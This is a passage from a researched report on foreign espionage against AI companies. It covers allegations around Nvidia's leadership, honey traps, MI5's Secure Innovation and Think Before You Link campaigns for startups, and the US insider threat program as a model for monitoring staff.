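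Figliuzzi writes that officials briefed Trump on the suspicion roughly a year before the story broke. People with knowledge of the intelligence told The New York Times that he was told at least twice that she was reporting to Chinese intelligence, according to Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026). Trump says nobody warned him about her. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, put the finding in a memo in late March 2026. The Times reported that other officials did not respond to his warning, according to Raw Story's *Trump officials brushed off Rubio's warning* (2026).

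Nvidia had also gone to the government with questions. In 2025 Teter learned that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed a Singaporean investigation of her. He contacted the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip rules. Its enforcement officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that dates his call to late summer. According to that report, the undersecretary's staff then had to send all their requests to Nvidia through him, and the Justice Department later asked them to pause the Megaspeed case.

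The enforcement officials had good reason to refuse, because the question came from a supplier of the company they were investigating. They may also have known nothing about a suspected spy. Jan Goldman, a former intelligence official, points out in Factkeepers' *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen* (2026) that Commerce is not one of the 18 agencies in the US intelligence community. But Teter's call showed that Nvidia's leaders were interested in Alice Huang's troubles. Anyone who knew about both the call and the intelligence would have had an obvious reason to brief the company.

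Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, so it had commercial grounds for caution about her. In May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, she approached a group of Nvidia employees and asked for a job in government affairs in China, but didn't get one. This was about two months after Rubio's memo, and a warning then could still have been useful.

Officials may have had good reasons for staying silent. They may have been protecting a source, or watching her to learn what she wanted. They may also have worried about whom to tell. The FBI took its warning about Twitter's engineer to the company's lawyers, but Nvidia's general counsel works for the chief executive, whom this warning concerned. The alternative was to tell the board about his private life, based on intelligence it couldn't examine.

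A less respectable explanation is that Huang's closeness to Trump affected how the FBI handled the matter. Jamie Gangel of CNN reported that it may have, according to Raw Story's *'Where was the FBI?'* (2026), but this remains a suspicion. The Justice Department's request to pause the Megaspeed case is consistent with it, but also with an effort to protect a larger investigation. A shortage of agents is a less likely cause. The Bulwark reports that the FBI has moved nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, but a single briefing takes very few people, and this case had reached the president.

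Trump wrote in November that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed any risk to national security. The FBI was already investigating by then, according to *Trump stands by Nvidia boss Jensen Huang despite spy scandal* (Wheatley, 2026), and the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness by 2 December, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Goldman complains that Congress has done little to examine the agencies responsible for counterintelligence. Senator Elizabeth Warren did ask at the Senate hearing why the government had let Huang put national security at risk, but she was talking about chip sales (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). In *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar,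 blamed the company's leaders, accusing both Huang and Teter of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage. If he is right, years of general briefings for executives had little effect on two of the people who most needed them.

### The woman at the gym

An engineer in Google's AI division handled a suspicious approach much better, according to IANS's summary of a New York Times investigation. In 2026, a woman started talking to him at a gym in New York. She said she came from a small California town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Something "felt off", so he reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the Times, but the conclusion that she was likely a spy is Google's, and no court has tested it.

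To report her, he had to notice an unlikely coincidence, have somewhere to report it, and expect that reporting a conversation with a woman at a gym wouldn't embarrass him, but he didn't need to know who she was working for. Google also told him the outcome, which companies say the FBI often fails to do for them.

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain influence over someone, had nearly doubled in a year. The summary doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from five to ten. Staff may also be reporting encounters they would once have ignored.

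In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave staff advice on recruitment and espionage, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. Avoiding strangers at these events is hard, since people go largely to meet them. It would be more practical to advise staff to tell security afterwards about anyone who knew a surprising amount about them or kept steering the conversation toward work.

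Some companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Such a rule would invite discrimination claims. It also would not have covered Jensen Huang, who was married, or Google's engineer, whom the woman approached in New York.

### Threats and pressure through relatives

A honey trap can also lead to blackmail, and some intelligence services start with threats. The Cipher Brief describes Chinese talent-recruitment programs that use pressure on families, along with national pride and career incentives, to reach scientists and mid-level engineers of Chinese descent abroad. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors in its filing for its stock market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join.

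The FBI can help most when the people making the threats come to the United States. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a New Jersey resident to return to China. The organizers had flown his elderly father over to pressure him. US prosecutors could also reach Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of watching a technology company's employees and their homes. Constantin identifies the company as Palantir, which makes data analysis software. Its staff needed someone to call about a stranger outside the house, and a briefing on fake recruiters would not have prepared them for that.

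If the threat is to a parent in Shanghai, the FBI can listen and advise, but it can't protect the parent. An engineer may reasonably fear that if she reports the threat, she will make things worse for her family and lose her job. Her company can offer to move her, at her request and at the same pay, to work that doesn't interest the foreign intelligence service. She could then truthfully say that she no longer has what it wants.

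## Secure Innovation and MI5's campaigns for startups and online contacts

If a foreign intelligence service threatens an engineer's family, a large company can move her to work that doesn't interest the service. A startup with a dozen people may have only one project, and it probably has no security department she could tell. In Britain, MI5 tries to help small firms like this through its advisory arm, NPSA, which replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) in 2023.

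NPSA's advice is open to companies with no government contract because foreign states also want unclassified commercial information. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, says on its *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* page that no business is too small or too young to be of interest, particularly if it has valuable technology. The Security Service Act, which limits what MI5 can tell an employer about a suspect, also makes protecting Britain's economic well-being from foreign threats one of MI5's functions. The advice contains no secret intelligence, so anyone can read it without a clearance, but a founder can't learn from it that MI5 is worried about a particular investor.

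### What a founder reads

MI5's main campaign for startups is Secure Innovation, which CPNI and the National Cyber Security Centre launched in May 2021. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector* lists the campaign's five principles: know the threats, secure your environment, secure your products, secure your partnerships and secure your growth. Under these principles, a founder should find out who might want the technology, put someone in charge of protecting it, build security into the product, and check investors, suppliers and collaborators, then repeat these steps as the company hires people and enters new countries.

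Suppose Ruth runs a 12-person startup in Leeds that trains AI models to predict faults in power grids. An investment fund registered in Luxembourg has offered to buy 20 percent of the company, and a researcher from a foreign university is about to join for six months.

Ruth would probably begin with the quick start guide, which is only a few pages long. The American edition, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Quick Start Guide* (2024), sets three tasks: make a board member responsible for security, list the business's most important assets, and record the threats to each one, with their likelihood and the damage they could do.

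The first task takes Ruth five minutes, because she and her co-founder are the only board members. It will get harder if the fund wants a seat, since whoever is responsible for security would then have to discuss the risks from investors with an investor present. She should agree with the fund beforehand that the founders will handle some security matters alone. Her list of assets includes the trained models, the grid data supplied by customers, and the notes on what the team tried and gave up on. The guide also counts people with particular knowledge as assets, and nearly everyone at this company has such knowledge.

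According to NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023), the full booklet for founders, a small company can't protect everything against every threat. It should put barriers around its most valuable assets and give access only to the people who need it. At Ruth's company everyone can open everything, and if she suddenly cut one person's access, the others would wonder what he had done. She could set permissions for the whole team before the researcher arrives, so that he joins under the same rules as everyone else.

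A separate booklet describes what can go wrong. Its American edition, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Scenarios and Mitigations* (2024), mixes real cases with composites that the British agencies supplied. In one composite, a visitor to a shared office takes documents about a manufacturing process from an empty desk. In another, an employee leaves his laptop in a hotel room during a conference, and his company later finds that someone attached an external drive and downloaded sensitive files. In a third, a fellow delegate at a conference asks an employee increasingly probing questions, follows up on a networking site and offers her free travel. Over three years she steals dozens of documents and datasets, which a rival company uses to get started.

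The real cases include that of Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer whom GE Aviation helped to catch. The composite cases are easier for a small firm to apply to itself, but they don't show how often such incidents happen.

### The researcher and the investor

NPSA recommends screening everyone who will have access to a company's important assets, including temporary staff. Its suggested checks include identity, nationality, immigration status, the right to work, employment and education history, references, and publicly available online information. A company should run the same checks on every newcomer, regardless of nationality.

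She would learn more by asking him who is paying for his visit, whether he has another post, and what he has promised to bring back. They can then agree in writing which project he will work on, who will own the results and what he may publish. He needs an account that gives him access to that project but not to the customers' grid data. He can still remember what he hears at lunch, so the founders also have to decide what to discuss in front of him.

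The travel advice is the easiest to follow. If Ruth speaks at a conference abroad, she can take a cheap encrypted laptop with only her slides on it and decide beforehand which questions she won't answer. When she gets back, she should tell her co-founder about anyone who seemed too curious.

Checking the fund takes more work. NPSA's *Background Checks Guidance* says the aim is to verify that a partner is who it claims to be, look for hidden control or influence, and find out whether its motives match the company's own. Ruth should trace the Luxembourg fund's ownership up to the people who ultimately benefit from it. The guidance lists free sources she can use, such as company registers, sanctions lists, patent databases, archived web pages and an Australian tracker of Chinese universities with defense links. If she reaches a company whose owners aren't public, she can ask the fund to name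 them. NPSA treats a lack of openness as a warning sign in itself.

The standard example of a bad investor is Future Aerospace, a Chinese company that agreed in October 2017 to pay £8 million for Smiths (Harlow), a British precision engineering firm. According to NPSA's booklet for investors, Smiths received the first £3 million, shared sensitive details and promised to train the buyer's engineers. Future Aerospace later withdrew, citing difficulty getting approval in China, and never paid the rest. Smiths reportedly lost its license to make military equipment for Western powers because of its Chinese links, and was facing administration, a form of insolvency, by February 2020. The account of the theft comes from Smiths, through press reports.

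The lesson of the American scenarios is that a company should hold back its intellectual property until the deal is final and the money has arrived. A fund is unlikely to pay for an AI company it can't examine, so this advice is better suited to selling a factory. Ruth could let the fund test her models on data it chooses, while keeping the code and the training method secret. She also shouldn't rely too heavily on a confidentiality agreement. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Key Considerations* (2024) asks founders how effective a contract would be if they had to enforce it abroad.

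Ruth may also be able to get the government's view of this fund. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, investors must get clearance before certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas, including AI. A 20 percent stake is below the 25 percent threshold for mandatory clearance. The fund could still notify the government voluntarily if the stake would give it real influence over the company, and she could make notification a condition of the deal. Notifying would delay her money, but officials can check things that aren't in a public register.

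NPSA also tries to reach founders through their investors. Its investor booklet acknowledges that a struggling startup may find it hard to make security a priority, and suggests questions for investors to ask, such as whether the board discusses security and where other investors' money comes from. ARIA, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, requires the companies it funds to take reasonable account of the Secure Innovation guidance, which makes founders more likely to read it.

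### The allied editions

At the Stanford summit in October 2023, the Five Eyes security chiefs announced five shared principles for technology companies. A year later, the five countries launched Secure Innovation as a joint campaign, with guidance for companies and investors. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation* page presents consistent advice as the main benefit, because startups, their investors and the people targeting them all work across borders.

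The American edition follows the British one closely but adapts it to US law. It refers founders to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign investments for security risks, and suggests they consider filing voluntarily. It also describes Chinese and Russian laws that can force a local partner to hand over data.

The Register's *Five Eyes nations tell tech startups to take infosec seriously. Again* (2024) mocked the allies for taking a year to produce "some scary travel advice" and a Secure Innovation placemat. That was a little unfair, because the agencies had also published guidance on due diligence and investment. But ODNI still dates every American document in the series October 2024, so none of them reflects the 2026 warnings about recruitment through job sites.

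### Security reviews for £500

Besides publishing advice, the British government pays £2,500 of the £3,000 cost of a security review, and the company pays the other £500. The company must be registered and trading in Britain, have fewer than 250 staff, and work in one of the 17 sensitive areas or in certain industries the government wants to promote. Ruth's startup would qualify, and she would also get a £300 voucher toward Cyber Essentials, a basic cybersecurity certificate.

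Once Innovate UK approves her application, Ruth chooses a reviewer from a list. The reviewers are independent professionals with recognized security qualifications, and NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre have trained them for the scheme. Ruth does some preparatory work, and then the reviewer visits the office and examines six areas:

- who is responsible for security
- the company's security culture
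- how it manages risk
- its cybersecurity
- its suppliers and partners
- its plans for incidents

The reviewer writes a report with recommendations and checks six months later what has changed. The reviewer doesn't try to break into the company's systems. The company gets no certificate for completing the process, because nobody verifies that it has carried out the recommendations.

Ministers launched the scheme on 10 July 2025, after a pilot in 2023, and offered up to 500 places. Places are first come, first served, and Business Wales was still advertising the first round as its deadline of 31 January 2026 approached, so they had probably not run out by then. The current round, open until 31 January 2027, offers more than 300 grants, and Innovate UK plans to support up to 1,000 firms in total by 2029. Innovate UK doesn't state on its page how many firms have completed a review.

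Firms that have taken part in the scheme seem to like it. Business West's *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* reports that participants came away understanding a wider range of risks and able to identify threats they hadn't considered. Business West helps to deliver the scheme and gives no numbers, so this is weak evidence of its effects. The firms' reasons for applying are more informative: some feared cyberattacks, some wanted to reassure customers and investors, and others wanted to protect their intellectual property from threats abroad. Business West doesn't list the fear that someone might recruit a firm's staff among these reasons.

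Small firms appear to need the help. *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, the UK government press release that launched the scheme, cites NPSA figures showing that 39 percent of companies have only one protective security or cyber measure and 55 percent don't screen new staff before hiring them. The release doesn't specify which companies NPSA asked or how many.

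Its other statistics are harder to interpret. After the 2023 pilot, 98 percent of participants said they now knew enough to identify threats to their business, and the same share promised to do more about security. Yet the release quotes Dan Jarvis, the security minister, as saying that 98 percent of businesses report lacking that knowledge. Both could be true, but it seems more likely that someone inverted one of the figures. A promise made just after a subsidized review doesn't show that a firm changed anything. The six-month visits could provide better evidence if the government published what the reviewers found.

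### Think Before You Link and the 10,000 approaches

MI5's other campaign, Think Before You Link, is meant to help individuals deal with fake profiles on networking sites. CPNI's security and behavioral science experts designed it, and the government's chief security officer launched it across the civil service in April 2021, according to CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021). The technology trade body techUK (2021) reports that CPNI's research found hostile states using psychological techniques from romance and financial scams.

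The campaign teaches people to recognize a suspect profile, realize the potential threat, report the profile to their security manager and remove it from their network. Employers can get posters and briefing materials. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a pack for senior managers, sets out four to six weeks of preparation and a 12-week campaign, after which the employer checks whether staff have reported more. That suits a government department better than Ruth's company, where 11 people work in one room.

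In 2022 CPNI added an app with a tool for checking suspicious profiles. People can use it without involving their employer, so it suits small firms better.

To show the scale of the problem, officials have relied on the figure of 10,000, but they and others have described it in different ways:

| Account | What the figure counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service World, 2021 | Cases known to MI5, across government and key industries | Five years |
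| techUK, 2021 | Government officials alone | Five years |
| UK government, 2022 | UK nationals from across society | "The last year" |
| The Security Institute, quoting MI5's chief, 2022 | Disguised approaches by foreign spies | None given |

The first version is the most reliable because Civil Service World's *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* reported it when the campaign began and gave the most detail. MI5 said it was aware of more than 10,000 cases in which malicious profiles had approached UK nationals, and that this was probably a conservative estimate. The figure counts only cases that came to MI5's attention, so it depends on how many people report approaches and how hard MI5 looks for them. MI5 didn't publish how many of the targets worked in technology. The 2022 announcement said all of these cases happened in a single year, which would make the annual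 rate about five times as high, but the shorter period is probably a mistake.

According to the same 2022 announcement, LinkedIn had blocked 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in half a year. This is weak evidence of espionage, since ordinary fraudsters also create fake accounts.

Academic work supports the concern about fake profiles more than it supports the numbers. The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* describes a study of 2,000 people who use social media for their careers, which concluded that such profiles, particularly on LinkedIn, are a leading cause of security breaches among professionals. But people who accept a fake recruiter's invitation seldom find out whether a spy, a competitor or a fraudster sent it, so a study of users can't reliably separate the three.

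### From fake profiles to job advertisements

In November 2025, MI5 alerted Parliament that Chinese spies were trying to reach lawmakers through LinkedIn, The Record reports. Such an alert is more useful than a poster because it warns a particular group that it is being targeted now. Startups have no equivalent of Parliament's mailing list, but the government could send a similar alert to firms that have applied for security reviews, since it has their contact details.

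The Five Eyes bulletin of 3 June 2026, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, says that recruiters had previously contacted their targets but were increasingly placing advertisements and waiting for applications. The Record writes of thousands of advertisements, but the bulletin gives no count and doesn't explain how the agencies linked the advertisers to China's military intelligence. It does say that the agencies have identified people who supplied information, and that some of them faced prosecution or lost their jobs or security clearances. So the agencies were working partly from real cases, although the bulletin doesn't say how many.

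The change weakens Think Before You Link. An employee who receives an invitation from a stranger can ignore it, but one who answers an advertisement expects to deal with strangers. She also has a strong reason to skip the third step, because reporting the recruiter to her security manager would reveal that she is looking for another job. A company can partly solve this by letting staff report a suspicious recruiter without explaining how they met, and by promising not to pass the report to their line manager.

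NPSA has separate guidance for job seekers, called Applicant Beware. In a statement to Parliament the day after the bulletin, Jarvis (2026) encouraged everyone to read it. The warning signs in the bulletin would help an AI engineer too, especially payment from an account in the name of someone who took no part in the recruitment. But an engineer could easily assume the bulletin didn't apply to her, because the advertisements it describes are for foreign policy and defense analysts.

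Its instructions are also written as if the reader works for a large employer. Anyone who suspects an approach is supposed to contact their organization's corporate security office, and the agencies say they are discussing the threat with such offices. At Ruth's company, Ruth handles security herself. The American edition adds the FBI's telephone number and website for tips, which would be more useful to an engineer at a small American firm.

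### Money and someone to call

A founder could fairly complain that the government has given her a list of security tasks but no money to carry them out and nobody to call. The review grant pays only for the review. If the reviewer recommends a better access control system or background checks, she has to pay for them herself, with money she could otherwise spend on an engineer's salary. Applicants must also confirm that they are willing to devote resources to security, which may put off the firms with the least to spare.

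If firms take all 1,000 places, the grants will total £2.5 million over several years, a small sum by government standards. In his June 2026 statement, Jarvis didn't mention startups in his list of measures, which included £170 million for the encrypted technology that civil servants use and £3 million over three years to help universities combat foreign interference.

Officials reply that a small company can do a lot to protect itself with little money. NPSA says protection can cost less than founders expect, and that good security makes a company more attractive to investors and customers. Innovate UK adds that foreign states weigh risks against benefits, so a company that is harder to steal from, and more likely to notice theft, is less likely to become a target. This is plausible if a spy would accept any decent AI company's methods. But a spy who wants Ruth's in particular may try harder,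 and one who gives up on her may target another startup. Ruth still has reason to protect herself, but the scheme could help its participants without reducing theft overall.

The government also offers firms people to contact, though this is a weaker answer. A firm that books a review deals with a named professional for at least six months. The new Economic Security Advisory Service brings official advice together for businesses of any size and holds round tables with them. Neither gives Ruth an intelligence officer to consult when something odd happens. The reviewer is a private consultant who can search the same registers she can, and a round table is not a suitable place to ask whether her visiting researcher is a spy.

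NPSA's booklet advises founders to keep a list of people to call in an incident, giving the web host, the IT support company and the insurer as examples. The American scenarios booklet, by contrast, tells companies to have an established relationship with their local FBI office.

MI5 couldn't assign an officer to every startup in Britain. But NPSA can already see the review reports, so it knows which small firms have sensitive technology and weak protection. It could give each of those firms' founders the name and number of someone to call.

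## The US government's insider threat program as a model for AI companies

NPSA can tell a founder like Ruth how to screen a visiting researcher, but screening ends once he has access to the company's systems and offices. The US government's insider threat program, built for its own staff after 2010, is the fullest official model for monitoring people who already have access.

### From the 2010 leaks to a federal program

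In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. Manning already had access to the files. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies had opened their networks to one another so that analysts wouldn't miss a warning in another agency's files, which meant a junior soldier could read State Department cables.

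President Obama wanted to keep the sharing and add safeguards. His Executive Order 13587 of 7 October 2011 required every agency with access to classified networks to set up an insider threat program and assess it each year. The order also created what became the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, with staff from the FBI and the national counterintelligence office. The Task Force had a year to write minimum standards for the whole executive branch. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reprints the order.

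Obama issued the standards on 21 November 2012, about six weeks after that deadline. The White House did not publish the details at first, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats*, so a company could not have copied them right away. DCSA told cleared companies to expect similar rules in *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, and since May 2016 the Pentagon's manual for contractors has required them to run insider threat programs. An AI company that holds a clearance therefore already needs such a program for its classified work.

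### What the standards require

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) divides 26 standards into six groups. The first standards concern the senior official who runs the program, requests funding from the head of the agency, and reports every year on results and obstacles. This official must consult lawyers and civil liberties staff and restrict the program's records to people who need them.

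The program relies on a central team, often called a hub, to combine records that different offices would otherwise hold separately. Security staff supply clearance files, building entry records, travel and foreign contact reports, financial disclosures and any polygraph results. The computer department supplies network logs, print logs and records of unauthorized use of removable media. Personnel staff supply payroll files, disciplinary files and requests to do outside work. The standards also entitle the hub to government intelligence on foreign adversaries.

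Agencies must be able to monitor what people do on classified networks. Cleared employees sign an agreement accepting that the agency may also monitor them on its unclassified networks and use the results against them. A banner on the screen reminds them of this. They take training within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. It covers how foreign services recruit insiders, what behavior should cause concern and how to report it.

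When something looks wrong, the hub makes a preliminary inquiry, documents it, and either resolves the matter or refers it to investigators. Under section 811 of a 1994 intelligence law, an agency must refer the matter to the FBI immediately if it has information that classified material may have reached a foreign power.

The National Insider Threat Task Force (2018) added a maturity framework, a set of optional improvements for agencies that wanted to go beyond the minimum. The Task Force chose not to write more standards, because an agency with a few hundred analysts and one with thousands of inspectors need different things. Agencies had binding orders from the president and a task force to help them, but many were still working to meet the 2012 standards in full six years later, according to the published questions and answers about the framework.

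### Versions for private companies

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Resources* page offers two guides for organizations outside government. One is for critical infrastructure companies, and the other, *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out*, is for organizations of any size that are just beginning to address insider threats.

In its own mitigation guide, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises companies to define the threat, detect worrying behavior, assess how likely the person is to do harm, and manage the case with a team from several departments. CISA includes violence and sabotage as well as theft, and it counts helping a troubled employee as a good outcome. NPSA advises employers to start with jobs rather than people, by working out which roles would let someone do the most damage and matching the screening and supervision to the role. That suits an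 AI company, where an assistant who books the executives' meetings may need closer attention than a senior engineer on a minor product.

No guide can give a private company the records a federal hub takes for granted:

| Record | Federal hub | AI company without classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Clearance investigation and later checks | A check at hiring, with the applicant's consent |
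| Travel and foreign contacts | Reports that staff must file | Business trips, and whatever staff agree to report |
| Finances | Disclosure filings | Payroll |
| Lie detector | Results, at agencies that use it | Almost never lawful |
| Computers and doors | Logs | Logs |
| Outside work | Requests for approval | A disclosure form, if the contract requires one |
| Foreign intelligence | Government reports | Public warnings and an occasional briefing |

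An AI company knows much more about what its employees do at work than about their lives outside it. This gap matters more when an employee sells what he remembers than when he copies files, because his debts, trips and new friends may be the only signs. Federal employees also accept intrusive questions because they can't do their jobs without a clearance, while an AI engineer who dislikes the questions can move to a competitor that doesn't ask them.

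### One alert, from the download to the FBI

Suppose Daniel works on customer software at a 900-person AI company in San Francisco. One Monday night he downloads 340 documents, nearly all of them about another team's training runs. He normally opens about 15 a week, so the monitoring software raises an alert.

On Tuesday morning an analyst on the company's insider-risk team sees Daniel's user name, the names of the files he downloaded and the download times. She can't open his personnel file or read his messages. Daniel had permission to open all the files, and he may be about to change teams. She opens a numbered case, and her manager approves two questions to the personnel department. It replies that Daniel has no planned transfer and has declared no outside work. It sends nothing about his performance, visa or family. She then searches public sources and finds that a foreign state university's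 website has listed him as deputy director of an AI institute since spring.

Daniel's title might be honorary, and he might have forgotten to list it on a form. But the company now has grounds to look further, and its lawyer approves a search of everything he has uploaded in the past 18 months.

On Wednesday at ten, Daniel tells his manager that he is leaving in two weeks. His company's personnel department tells the insider-risk team about every resignation within an hour, while at many companies the security staff would only hear when it was time to collect his laptop. By noon the search has found 290 of Monday's files in a personal cloud account, along with several hundred from earlier months.

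Four people now know the whole story: the analyst, her manager, the lawyer and the executive responsible for the program. Daniel's manager knows only that he has resigned. The lawyer calls the FBI that afternoon, before anyone confronts Daniel. The company preserves the logs on its own initiative and records that it did so. It moves Daniel to the restricted account that every departing employee gets, so he can't tell from losing his access that he is under suspicion.

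If the company had called on Tuesday, it could have told the FBI only that Daniel had read some documents and held a second post. Waiting until the end of his notice would have left agents only hours to get a warrant, as happened with Ding at Google. An uncleared company has no equivalent of section 811 to settle the timing, so it should write its own rule in advance. A reasonable rule would be to call the same day if there is evidence that important files have left the company's control and the employee is either about to leave or has concealed a foreign link. If the FBI declined the case, the company would have to interview Daniel itself and perhaps sue.

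If the search had found no uploads, the analyst's manager should have asked Daniel about the download. If he had an innocent explanation, such as a colleague wanting his opinion on the training runs, the company would close the case, tell him to declare the university post, and leave no note in his file that he had been under suspicion.

### What AI companies have built

The largest AI companies are now hiring for counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026, by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia hired 16 in the year its chief executive's affair became public. The figures depend on which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence, but they show a clear increase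 at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Constantin reports that Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

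In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider risk investigator with three years' experience, offering $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it was looking for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The senior investigator would combine logs, forensic evidence, entry records and interviews, and work with the legal and personnel departments, much as a federal hub does.

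Companies are also restricting access to parts of their offices. Constantin reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off some areas, and separates meeting rooms for visitors from private ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Files have been harder to separate. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work and its model weights elsewhere, under strict controls.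 In August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, a much larger commitment than 22 hires.

### Applicants using false identities

Most of the federal program concerns people whom the government has already investigated. AI companies also have to deal with applicants who aren't who they claim to be. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Companies also list hypothetical risks in such filings, but this one had already occurred. The statement gives no numbers and doesn't identify who the applicants were working for.

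The best-documented false applicants are North Koreans who take remote technology jobs, mainly to earn money for their government. In January 2025 the FBI warned that some had also copied companies' code to their own accounts and, when employers discovered them, threatened to release it unless the companies paid.

An ordinary background check may miss applicants using stolen identities because the identity often belongs to a real American with a clean record. The FBI therefore advised employers to verify identity during interviews, at hiring and throughout employment, in person as much as possible. It suggested comparing applications for repeated phone numbers and résumé text, asking casual questions about where the applicant lives or studied, and training recruiters to recognize AI face-swapping. After someone starts work, the company should watch for unusual remote connections and limit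 the new account's access.

These checks matter more as forgery gets easier. Anthropic (2025), in a report on misuse of its own models, found fraudsters using AI to create false identities. The simplest countermeasure is to have every new employee collect their laptop in person and show identification. The rule should cover everyone, because a North Korean using a stolen identity won't have a Korean name. A startup that never meets its hires loses this protection, but it could pay to fly each of them in once.

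### Whether such programs catch insiders

There is little public evidence either way. The 2012 policy gave agencies 180 days, until May 2013, to set up their programs. That month, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, flew to Hong Kong with a large collection of its documents. The programs had had another ten years to develop when investigators arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Members of his unit had noticed him reading intelligence he didn't need, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them had failed to report it fully, and a hub can only combine the information it receives.

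These are famous failures, and they leave out the times when monitoring worked as a deterrent, such as when an analyst decides against copying a file because a banner reminds him of it. The government's own reviews don't show how well the programs work either. By 2017 the Task Force had examined more than 85 agencies' progress on the 26 standards, but these reviews checked whether a program had the required parts rather than whether it found anyone.

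Monitoring software also produces mostly false alarms when few employees are thieves. Suppose five of a company's 5,000 employees are stealing files, and its software flags four of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. About 50 of the 54 alerts would concern honest people. Now suppose the hub keeps only the flagged employees who have also given notice or concealed an outside job, and that three of the four thieves have done so but only one in 20 of the honest employees. About six people remain, and about half of them are thieves. This is the strongest case for combining records. In practice the gain would be smaller, because honest people who are about to resign also tend to download things, such as examples of their own work.

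Companies could learn more by testing themselves. A trusted employee can copy some marked files, with the lawyer's knowledge, and the company can measure how long it takes anyone to ask why. SentinelOne's *Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises* describes a broadly similar test from 2022, in which the security vendor's advisers ran more than 100 insider scenarios at one company and found its detection and response mostly inadequate. SentinelOne sells such services, but the method is sound.

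The closest thing to an independent assessment of the leading AI companies' security is a set of reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND, a research organization. Level three is supposed to stop criminal gangs and insiders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts both companies "at or just below" level three, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below it. By either account, neither company could be confident of stopping a capable insider.

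### Cost, trust and open research

Most of the counterintelligence jobs that Revelio tracks pay $200,000 to $500,000. At a startup with 20 people, one such hire would cost as much as an engineer. Ma also quotes a security consultant who says that demand for experienced people already exceeds supply. The Task Force also wants a working group with members from eight offices, plus lawyers and privacy officials. At Ruth's company, she would have to fill most of those roles herself.

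The Task Force's advice to agencies that are short of money is more useful to her. It tells them to assess the risks, decide which standards to pay for, and have the leadership accept the remaining risk in writing. A small company can turn on the logs its cloud provider offers and have a founder review them weekly. It can also limit who opens the training code, ask about outside jobs, and check the uploads of anyone who resigns. These steps take a few hours a week and would have a fair chance of catching Daniel.

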